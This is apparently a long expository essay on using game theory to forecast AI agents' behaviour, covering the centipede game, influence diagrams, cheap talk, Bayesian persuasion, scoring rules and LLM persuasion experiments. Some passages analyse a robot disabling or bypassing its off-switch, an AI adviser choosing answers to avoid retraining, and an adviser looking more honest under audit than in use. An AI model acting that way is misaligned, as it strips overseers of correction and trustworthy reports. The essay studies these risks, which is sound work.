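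That result depends on what A believes B will do. Suppose A plans to pass now and take at move 3, and thinks B will pass at move 2 with probability *p*. A then expects 0.20(1 − *p*) + 1.60*p*, which is more than the 0.40 from taking now if *p* is above 1/7. The payoffs double with each move, so the same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3.

A planner with a few levels of reasoning will usually pass. If a level-0 player passes half the time, then at level 1, A passes at both of its moves, while B passes at move 2 and takes at move 4. At level 2, A expects B to take at move 4, so it takes at move 3. At level 3, B expects A to do this and takes at move 2. A doesn't take at move 1 until level 4.

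People mostly passed too. According to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player took immediately in 7% of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games, 1% of their six-move games and 15% of games with higher stakes. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) reports a replication in which play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that players thought there was a small chance of meeting an altruist. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B is an altruist, who always passes. An ordinary B can then gain by sometimes passing at move 2, so that A thinks B may be an altruist and passes at move 3. In equilibrium, the probability that B passes at move 2 is 35%, counting both types. A expects 0.69 from passing at move 1, compared with 0.40 from taking. By the same calculation, A should pass at move 1 whenever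 the chance of an altruist is above 1/49, or about 2%.

However, altruism can't be the whole explanation. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* reports on a version where the total amount of money never grows, so passing creates no surplus for an altruist to give away. Players still often didn't take the money at once. One possible reason is that they make errors of the kind that quantal response equilibrium models.

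People who can reason backwards may still pass in the centipede game. In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) tested chess players at two tournaments. In an earlier experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, chess players who faced each other had taken at the first move in 69% of games. Levitt and colleagues found that only 3.9% of games ended this way, and none of their 16 grandmasters with the first move took. Their players also played a race in which two people take turns to add a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. The player who moves second can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on, which takes backward reasoning but no trust in the opponent. Nearly 60% of the chess players solved this game, yet none of those who reasoned perfectly took at the first move of the centipede game. To predict whether an agent will end the game early,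 a forecaster therefore needs to know what the agent expects of its opponent at least as much as how well it can plan.

How the agent enters its choices can also matter. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people play six centipede games, either move by move or by choosing in advance when they would take (*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*). Ordinary game theory treats the two as equivalent, but people took later when they chose in advance. A version of the cognitive hierarchy model predicts this. In the four-move game, a level-0 player who chooses move by move passes at its first move half the time. A level-0 player who chooses in advance picks at random from "take at my first move", "take at my second move" and "never take", so it passes at its first move two times in three. Higher-level players then have more reason to pass as well. The shift was in the predicted direction in all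 six games. By the same logic, an AI agent that commits to a whole plan might behave differently from one that decides step by step, even in the same game.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Solving any of these models requires numbers that a forecaster may not have. An *influence diagram* requires less information. It shows the agent's decision, its payoff and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

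Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to ask which variables an agent with a single decision might want to learn or control. One of their examples is a system that chooses posts for a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks:

posts → opinions → clicks

This path means the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, for example because a more emotional user is easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the payoff. The diagram can therefore rule an incentive out whatever the numbers are, but it can't confirm one, because a path creates an incentive only for some numbers, which may not be the real ones.

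It also suggests a remedy, which is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, provided the predictions ignore the changes.

Another example shows why benefiting from knowing something differs from responding to it. A university uses a system to predict applicants' grades. In the example, race affects which school an applicant attended, school affects grades, and gender affects neither. If the system sees the school, learning the applicant's race would not improve its predictions. But its predictions still respond to race, because changing the applicant's race could change the school. If the university hides the school, the predictions stop responding to race, but learning the applicant's race would now improve them. Learning the applicant's gender would not improve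 the predictions in either case.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, that they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, and that the person drawing them has to know what causes what.

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and payoffs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) builds on this work with *causal games*, which also represent how each agent's policy depends on the other policies and on the rules of the game. In the paper's example, a worker who may be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees only whether the worker has a degree.

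The diagram shows that each side's best policy depends on the other's. A degree is evidence of hard work only if hard-working people are more likely to get one, and getting one is worthwhile only if the firm rewards it. A forecaster therefore has to solve the two policies together. If the hiring system could directly observe whether the worker was hard-working, the firm's best policy would no longer depend on the worker's, so the forecaster could solve the firm's policy first and the worker's afterwards. The forecaster can work all this out from the diagram's arrows, without knowing any payoffs.

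Predicting what happens after a change does require knowing the payoffs. In the example, a job gives the worker a payoff of 5, and going to university reduces the payoff by 1 for a hard-working person and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker. If half of all workers are hard-working, there is an equilibrium in which everyone goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

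If the university closes after the hiring system's policy is fixed, the system rejects everyone, and the firm loses 0.5 per applicant on average. If the firm can adapt the policy to the closure, the system hires everyone, and the firm gains 0.5 per applicant. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. For a trained system, this is Kenton and colleagues' distinction between changing the incentives before and after training.

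### A planner that is unsure of its goal

Designers want an agent to have an incentive to respond to its off-switch but no incentive to control it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether a robot would meet both conditions if it wanted whatever a human wanted but wasn't sure what that was.

The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose it thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true and never makes mistakes, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot keeps its off-switch because the human's decision gives it information about its own goal.

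People do make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20*e* = 6 − 14*e*.

This falls below 0 once *e* is above 3/7, or about 43%, and the robot then prefers to switch itself off. The threshold depends heavily on the robot's confidence:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Robot defers if the error rate is below | Otherwise it |
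|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 43% | switches itself off |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% | acts without asking |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5% | acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | acts without asking |

A robot that is certain an action is good has a reason to bypass any human who might err, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In their model, the human errs less often when more is at stake, so deferring works better in important decisions than it would if the error rate were constant.

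Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot's uncertainty should be accurate. Making the robot as unsure as possible would make it less useful, and they find that the loss from too much uncertainty grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the original analysis of human error, which assumed that the robot's beliefs were normally distributed and that the human's errors followed the logit form. The later paper describes these assumptions as unrealistic. It allows any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

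The most serious objection is that the robot in the game can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Arbital calls a closely related difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*: once an agent has learned everything it can about its goal, any remaining uncertainty gives it no further reason to let humans correct it.

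Ryan Carey raised another objection in 2018, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The robot defers only if its designers gave it a sensible range of possible goals. If a programming error makes it certain of the wrong goal, the last row of the table applies, and the robot will ignore the human when she most needs to stop it.

The human may also know less than the robot. Suppose the robot has discovered that the action is worth +10 but can't show her the evidence. If she still judges by the average of −2, she will rationally switch the robot off, so the robot does better by acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the two sides don't observe everything.

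### Limited planners and missing equilibria

An equilibrium calculation normally assumes that every player can use any strategy, but real planners can't. A robot may have a broken motor, be unable to tell two situations apart, or search only a few moves ahead. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011) defines a *restricted equilibrium* as one in which no player can gain by switching to another strategy it can use.

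Limiting what one player can do can change the equilibrium, and so the forecast, for both players. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the usual equilibrium is for both players to play each action a third of the time. In one of Bowling and Veloso's examples, one player must play paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half freely between rock and scissors. In equilibrium, this player plays rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth. The unrestricted opponent never plays rock, plays scissors two-thirds of the time and paper one-third, and wins 1/6 per round on average.

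Limited search has similar effects. The delivery robot that looks two days ahead keeps taking the fast road until it breaks down. A company that sells replacement robots should plan for those breakdowns, even though a robot that looked further ahead would avoid them.

Limits can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none if neither player can randomise, for the same reason as matching pennies. Players who keep learning the best response to each other in such a game will never settle into stable behaviour, however long they train.

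Bowling and Veloso prove that a one-shot game still has an equilibrium if, whenever a player can use two strategies, it can also use any weighted average of them. This isn't enough in games with several states. Their counterexample is a zero-sum game in which each player has to use the same probabilities in every state, as an agent might if it couldn't tell the states apart. Whatever probabilities one player chooses, the other can do best only by picking one action with certainty, but no pair of such choices is stable. When players discount future rewards, an equilibrium is guaranteed if each player can average its strategies separately in each state. A planner that recognises its situation but can't carry out certain actions may meet this condition, while one that confuses two situations may not.

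## How can an agent that gives advice be modelled?

An *adviser* is an agent that affects outcomes only through what it tells a decision-maker. Language models already do this when they summarise job applications or recommend products, and some researchers have proposed limiting very powerful AI systems to answering questions. An adviser can still steer a decision if it knows more than the decision-maker and wants something different. To predict what it will say, a forecaster needs to know how far its interests differ from the decision-maker's, and whether it can choose each answer after seeing the facts.

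### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose a company asks a cloud provider's AI model how much to spend on computing next year, up to $1 million. The model knows the right amount, but the company considers every amount in that range equally likely. Let ω be the right amount and *a* the amount the company spends, both in millions of dollars. The company's loss is (*a* − ω)². The model's loss is (*a* − ω − *b*)², where the bias *b* is 0.05, so its loss is lowest when the company spends $50,000 too much.

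Economists call this *cheap talk*, meaning communication that doesn't itself change anyone's payoff and that the listener can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis. If the company believed every figure, the AI model would add $50,000 to the truth. The company would expect this and subtract $50,000, so the AI model would add more, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an equilibrium.

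Rough reports can be credible. Suppose the model reports only which of several ranges contains the right amount, and the company spends the midpoint of that range. At the boundary between two ranges, the model must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred amount there must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the model prefers spending *b* more than the right amount, each range must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the one below. If three ranges cover a total length of 1 and the first has length *L*, then *L* + (*L* + 0.2) + (*L* + 0.4) = 1, so *L* is about 0.133.

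| Message | Right amount | Company spends |
|---|---|---|
| "low" | below $133,000 | $67,000 |
| "medium" | $133,000 to $467,000 | $300,000 |
| "high" | above $467,000 | $733,000 |

When the right amount is exactly $133,000, the model wants the company to spend $183,000, which is equally far from $67,000 and $300,000. Four ranges wouldn't fit, because the increases alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. In general, *N* messages can carry meaning only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is below 1. For two messages, this requires a bias below 0.25. From 0.25 upwards the model conveys nothing, and the company spends $500,000 whatever it hears. (The original proof of the general theorem contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed in a *Corrigendum* without changing the result.)

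Advice should grow vaguer as the agent's interests diverge from those of the person it advises. The advice can remain true, as every message in the table does, so a forecaster who looks only for lies would miss the effect. "Low" is the most precise message because an agent that prefers more spending has little reason to say it falsely.

The model itself is worse off because it lacks credibility. Its average loss with three messages is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting the exact amount. There are also worse equilibria, including one in which the company ignores the model's messages because they are uninformative, and the model gains nothing by making them informative because the company ignores them.

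Checking for lies can change the forecast, even if nobody punishes silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which advisers can withhold information but can't lie. For example, suppose each seller has a certificate of their product's true quality. The seller with the best product shows theirs, so buyers conclude that the silent sellers' products are worse. The seller with the next-best product then does better by showing theirs too, and the same reasoning applies down to the worst. This only works if buyers know that every seller has a certificate. Similarly, an AI model that might not know the answer reveals less by staying silent.

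### An adviser that commits to a rule

The cloud provider's model would gain by committing to honesty, but committing to a different rule would usually benefit it more. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses in advance how to produce information and then can't hide or distort the result.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result.

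The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. The guilty make up 30% of all defendants, and innocent defendants reported as guilty make up another 30% (0.7 × 3/7). After a "guilty" report, the chance of guilt is therefore one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour). She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

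| What the prosecutor can do | Defendants convicted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything after learning the truth | 0% | 70% |
| Commit to revealing everything | 30% | 100% |
| Commit to the rule that suits him best | 60% | 70% |

The only limit on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs must average to her initial belief. Here she ends up believing that guilt has a 50% chance in 60% of cases and no chance in the other 40%, which averages 30%. The prosecutor does best by making the "innocent" reports certain and the "guilty" reports only just convincing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a general version of both features. A forecaster should therefore expect a committed persuader's reports to be reliable when they go against its interests and barely good enough to act on when they favour them.

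The judge gains nothing from this investigation, since she would also have been right 70% of the time by acquitting everyone. She could do better by making her own public commitment to convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor could then mislabel at most one innocent defendant as guilty for every nine guilty ones. Convictions would fall to 33%, and the judge would be right about 97% of the time. *Information Bargaining* (2025) similarly argues that the sender's advantage comes partly from moving first and partly from having private information.

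Another difference from cheap talk is that a committed sender can reveal less when the two sides' interests move closer together, as Kamenica and Gentzkow find. So a developer who makes a model's goals slightly better can't assume that its advice will become more informative.

### Which assumption fits an AI model?

Training fixes a model's policy before any user asks it anything, which looks like commitment. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models it this way, treating the release of a particular version as the developer's commitment to a rule for conversation. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) instead models advice as cheap talk, because the model answers after seeing the relevant facts and can't commit to a rule that outsiders have verified.

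I think much of this disagreement is about who the sender is. If a developer shapes a model's answers in advance, and users can measure how often its recommendations turn out well, the developer is in the prosecutor's position. But a model can have a fixed policy of giving whichever answer best serves its goals in each case, and it then behaves like an adviser who has committed to nothing. Commitment also has no effect on a user who doesn't know the rule, and whoever deploys the model may change its instructions after users have tested it.

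Commitment can also be partial. In an experiment that Frechette (2017) presented, the sender picks a rule for choosing messages, which the receiver sees, then learns the facts and can secretly revise the message. The receiver gets the message from the original rule with probability ρ and the revised one otherwise. The game is cheap talk when ρ = 0 and Bayesian persuasion when ρ = 1.

The prosecutor example shows what happens in between. When the prosecutor is free to revise, he always says "guilty", so revisions alone give a "guilty" report to a share 1 − ρ of innocent defendants. The judge convicts only if the total share of innocent defendants reported "guilty" is at most 3/7. If ρ is below 4/7, or about 57%, she therefore ignores every report and convicts nobody. Above that, the prosecutor still gets 60% of defendants convicted, but his visible rule has to mislabel fewer innocent defendants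 to make up for the revisions. At ρ = 0.8, the visible rule mislabels only 2/7 of them, although 3/7 still get a "guilty" report. Similarly, if an AI adviser sometimes departs from its tested behaviour, an audit could make it look more honest than it is in use.

UK AISI points out that AI advisers also differ from the senders in most economic models because training can change their goals in response to what they say. An adviser with this information may choose its answers partly to avoid being changed. A forecaster who considered only the decision at hand would then leave out one of the adviser's payoffs.

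### Advisers paid for accuracy

An adviser can be modelled as an agent that cares only about its score for accuracy. A *scoring rule* calculates that score from the adviser's prediction and the observed outcome. The rule is *proper* if the adviser maximises its expected score by reporting what it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. The *quadratic* rule, which is strictly proper, doubles the probability that the adviser gave to the actual outcome and then subtracts the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. An adviser that thinks an event has a 40% chance expects a score of 0.52 if it reports 40%, and 0.50 if it reports either 30% or 50%.

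*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how scoring an adviser's predictions can fail to reward honesty when the predictions guide a decision. A company is choosing between wind and solar energy. It will invest in whichever the adviser says is more likely to be profitable, and it can score only the prediction for the investment it makes. Suppose the adviser believes that wind has a 40% chance of profit and solar a 33% chance. If it reports both honestly, the company chooses wind and the adviser expects a score of 0.52. If it lies only about wind, saying it has no chance, the company chooses solar and the adviser expects 0.56. The lie doesn't lower the adviser's score, because nobody finds out how wind would have done.

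The adviser prefers solar because solar's result is more predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an extreme case. The best action leads to one of *m* equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to end badly. An honest adviser earns an average of 1/*m* for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser recommends the bad one. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem extends beyond the quadratic rule. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably make a single adviser honest about that action.

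Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every action can be strictly best for the adviser only if the decision-maker takes each action with some probability. Suppose the company follows the advice nine times in ten and otherwise makes the other investment, then divides the adviser's score by the probability that it would make the investment it did. The adviser's expected total is then its score for wind plus its score for solar, whichever investment the company is more likely to make. An honest adviser expects 0.52 + 0.56 = 1.08, and one that lies about wind expects 0.20 + 0.56 = 0.76. However, the company must sometimes make an investment it believes is worse, which few people would agree to if one of the options were a disaster.

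Another solution is to give the adviser a share in the result. An adviser with 1% of a company's profits would recommend whatever it expected to earn the company the most. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that offering shares at many different prices also reveals how good the adviser thinks its recommendation is. If each share pays $100 when the project succeeds, an adviser who thinks the chance is 40% buys every share priced below $40. They also prove that a rule that ensures good recommendations can't strictly reward honesty about other features of the predicted results, such as how risky the project is. The decision-maker also has to put a value on every outcome, which is hard for the open-ended tasks that people give to AI.

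An adviser may care about the decision as well as its own score, as the cloud provider's model does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs payments for such advisers, which Chen and colleagues describe as compensation for what the adviser loses when the decision-maker takes an action the adviser likes less. The method assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being predicted. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) likewise scores a recommendation against something that doesn't depend on whether anyone follows it, such as a laboratory test that confirms a diagnosis whatever treatment the doctor chose.

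### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also affect the outcome without anyone asking for a recommendation. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. Suppose the chance of a fuel shortage is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast. Drivers who read a forecast fill their tanks early, so publishing a forecast of *r* makes the chance 0.2 + 0.6*r*. The quadratic rule then gives these expected scores:

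| Published forecast | Actual chance of a shortage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.60 |

The only accurate forecast is 50%, and it has the lowest expected score. An adviser that maximises its score would announce that a shortage is either impossible or certain, since these two forecasts have equal expected scores. If forecasts had a weaker effect, making the chance of a shortage 0.2 + 0.2*r*, the best-scoring forecast would be 17% and the accurate one 25%.

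An adviser that only learns from past data behaves differently. It might forecast 0%, observe shortages 20% of the time, forecast 20%, observe 32%, and so on until it settles at 50%. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*, meaning that the forecast is the best one for the conditions it creates. They show that retraining reaches such a point under certain assumptions, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability without those assumptions.

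A stable forecast can still do harm. The adviser that settles on a forecast of 50% has a perfect record, but it has raised the chance of a shortage from 20% to 50%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) studies cases like this, in which predictors shape events while their predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the true outcomes. An adviser's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it has no influence.

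A forecaster has to know whether the adviser chooses its predictions based on their consequences. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways this could happen even if developers don't intend it. For example, a model might learn to search for high-scoring answers, or competition might favour models whose influence happens to improve their scores.

One way to remove the incentive is to score an answer only when nobody has read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if it expected nobody to read its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a separate part of the system occasionally withholds an answer from users, so they can ask for the best prediction of a world without the answer. In the shortage example, the oracle would say 20%. This would be wrong once drivers had read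 it, but it can be more useful than a self-fulfilling prediction, particularly as a warning that people can act on. Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth* oracle, which limits manipulation by restricting how much information an answer can contain.

A user could instead ask for a separate prediction for each response they might make. If a prediction affects the outcome only through the user's response, none of these predictions changes the outcome it predicts. But the user then has to choose a response, and the adviser can influence that choice, as in the wind and solar example.

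### Using several advisers

Hudson's solution to the choice problem is to have two or more advisers compete. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. In the energy example, suppose both know the true chances, and the company goes by the more optimistic prediction for each investment. If both say that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and both score 0. If one adviser instead gives the honest 40%, the company chooses wind and that adviser expects a score of 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. If both are honest, each expects 0, and neither gains by steering the company towards a more predictable investment, because predictability raises the other adviser's accuracy just as much.

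Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company chooses the best action and both advisers are honest about it. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this, so zero-sum incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The proof assumes that the advisers have the same information. In an experiment with small neural networks, eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, ordinary training made the predictor very accurate about the actions the user took but progressively less accurate overall across the eight actions. With zero-sum training, accuracy improved on both measures and the user's payoffs kept rising.

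Advisers that care about the decision itself need a different arrangement. In 2002 the economist Marco Battaglini showed that two biased advisers can reveal everything, even through cheap talk, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a company has to set budgets for computing and for staff. One adviser wants too much spent on computing, the other too much on staff, and both know the right amounts. The company can ask the first only about staff and the second only about computing. Each then has the same interests as the company on the question it answers, so neither gains by lying.

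This works because the advisers' biases point in different directions and the company knows those directions. If both advisers want more spent on computing and neither is biased about staff, the company has no unbiased adviser to ask about computing. To know the directions, the company must also infer the advisers' goals, which is difficult.

Collina and colleagues' condition is that some weighted combination of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's own, even if no single adviser's does. In their example, a doctor consults AI models whose payoffs favour both patients' recovery and the drugs of the companies behind the models. If every relevant company has a model, the biases cancel in the average, because one company's gain is another's loss.

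Suppose drug A is right for half of all patients and drug B is right for the other half. The right drug gives the patient a benefit of 1, and the wrong drug gives a benefit of 0. Each model's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.8 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug or minus 0.8 if she prescribes the other.

| What the doctor does | Doctor gets | Model A gets | Model B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
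| Always prescribes A | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Learns the right drug for each patient | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model A would stay silent if it were the only adviser and the doctor prescribed A by default. But model B does better by telling her the truth, so silence isn't an equilibrium when both models are available. More generally, if the doctor is doing worse than she could, the weighted average of the models' payoffs is also lower than it could be, so at least one model gains by revealing what she needs to know.

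That argument requires any single model to be able to tell the user her best action on its own. Collina and colleagues weaken this requirement for users who make quantal response errors, and remove it for users who test all the models and then use only the best one. All three results assume that developers commit to their models' behaviour and that users know it or can measure it.

Biases that all the models share are a more serious problem, because no weighted average removes them. If every model gained from longer conversations, competition would not shorten them. Models that interact repeatedly might also keep each other silent by threatening retaliation, as the folk theorem allows. The results here cover only developers who choose once.

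Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable combinations exist. They wrote a prompt to represent a person's values, had a language model rephrase it 100 times, and used each version to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best combination matched the original prompt's judgements substantially better than the best single version did. This test favours combinations, because rephrasing mostly produces scattered errors, which averaging tends to remove. Combinations of language models also matched people's real answers to opinion surveys better than individual models did, which is more convincing evidence.

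### Language models in the adviser's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested the cheap-talk forecast. Eight language models each received a number between 0 and 1, a bias and the payoff rule, and sent a message to a receiver. The full study made 39,569 calls to the models. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with the models' behaviour under the basic prompts, on a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything). It leaves out one model that often ignored the required format.

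| Bias | Meaningful messages in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still revealed far more than it predicts. They typically reported the true number plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest made little difference. People in laboratory experiments also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts.

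Level-k reasoning fits the models' behaviour better. If a level-0 receiver believes every number, a level-1 adviser should report the true number plus its bias. A receiver who takes this report literally does what the adviser wants, while one who knows the bias subtracts it and learns the truth.

The receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure that had learned from the models' own messages how to correct for the bias. Being vague doesn't benefit an adviser facing such a receiver. At a bias of 0.12, the adviser loses 0.014 on average by revealing everything and would lose 0.050 by using the two-message equilibrium strategy. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would do if vagueness helped them. Some of them could be strategically vague when prompted. After the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models named a correct range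 in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. When the researchers gave a number of ranges too large to work, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored it and named the correct ranges, in 9% to 35% of messages. For the rest, the results can't show whether the models worked out an equilibrium or recalled a known formula.

*Information Bargaining* also found that models differ widely in how well they reason about advice. It gave five language models 62 persuasion problems with known solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 gave answers close enough to the theory for the researchers to use them in further experiments.

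*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured how far seven language models could shift another model's opinion on 475 debatable claims. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuasive, raising support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62 points. Cheng and You also trained a small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it persuaded the receiver, and its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

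These results are only a loose test of Bayesian persuasion, because the persuaders didn't commit to a rule that the receivers could see. The size of the shifts also suggests that the receivers were easier to move than the theory's rational receiver, whose beliefs must stay the same on average. With a single message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. A forecaster who had measured DeepSeek-R1's skill on only one of these receivers would have been badly wrong about the others.

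## How can an open-ended situation be made small enough to solve?

Most of the games so far have had two players with a few actions each, because larger games quickly become too big to write down. Suppose ten companies each have an AI agent that sets one of five prices. There are 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, possible combinations of prices, and each combination gives all ten agents a payoff, so the full table has 97,656,250 entries. With twenty agents, it has nearly two quadrillion. Nobody can estimate that many payoffs, so a forecaster has to shrink the game first, which always means assuming that some part of the situation doesn't matter.

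If the agents are interchangeable, only the number choosing each price matters. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) gives the formula for counting the distinct combinations. Ten agents and five prices produce 1,001 combinations, which contain only 3,575 different payoffs. This *symmetry* is plausible for copies of one model with the same instructions, but less so for agents whose companies have different costs. A forecaster can relax the assumption by sorting agents into roles, such as buyers and sellers, and treating them as interchangeable only within a role.

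*Local interaction* is the assumption that each agent's payoff depends on only a few others, as when a shop competes only with its neighbours. If each agent has five possible actions, and its payoff depends on its own action and those of three others, its payoff table has 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 entries, and ten agents need 6,250 in total.

| Assumption | Payoffs for 10 agents | Payoffs for 20 agents |
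|---|---|---|
| None | 97,656,250 | about 1.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Two roles of equal size | 88,200 | 7,157,150 |
| All agents interchangeable | 3,575 | 44,275 |
| Each payoff depends on four agents | 6,250 | 12,500 |

If agents interact only locally, doubling their number only doubles the size of the payoff table. But this assumption excludes anything that connects all the agents at once, such as a shared supplier that runs out of stock.

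### A game that fits on a computer can still be hard to solve

In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou published a proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* in games with several players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the same for two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the obvious way to find it is to follow a path that may be very long. The search is like walking through a building where every room has at most one way in and one way out. Someone who starts in a room with no way in will eventually reach a room with no way out, but a short description can define a building with an enormous number of rooms. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible, but decades of work have not produced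 one.

The result concerns the hardest games. Two-player zero-sum games are much easier to solve, and many other games have structure that helps. Checking a proposed equilibrium is also far easier than finding one. In the ten-agent pricing game, a forecaster can check one combination of prices by comparing it with only the 40 others in which a single agent changes its price.

PPAD-completeness is a bigger problem for the claim that agents will reach an equilibrium. If some process of learning or bargaining quickly led agents to an equilibrium in every game, a forecaster could simulate it to find equilibria quickly, which no known method can do for every game. The computer scientist Kamal Jain made this point about markets, saying that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, neither can the market. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously remove the problem, since AI agents also have to compute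 their choices. Anyone who expects agents to reach equilibrium in a large game should be able to say what makes that game easy to solve. The theorem doesn't show that agents will miss the equilibrium in any particular game.

Approximate equilibria are easier to find, but a loose approximation may be of little use. Wellman and colleagues describe a quick method for two players whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It starts with any action for the first player, finds the second player's best response, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The second player plays its best response, and the first player chooses between its two actions with equal probability. If each player has 1,000 actions, the method checks only 1,999 of the million combinations. However, a player could still gain up to 0.5 by switching, half the range of possible payoffs.

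### Treating a crowd as one opponent

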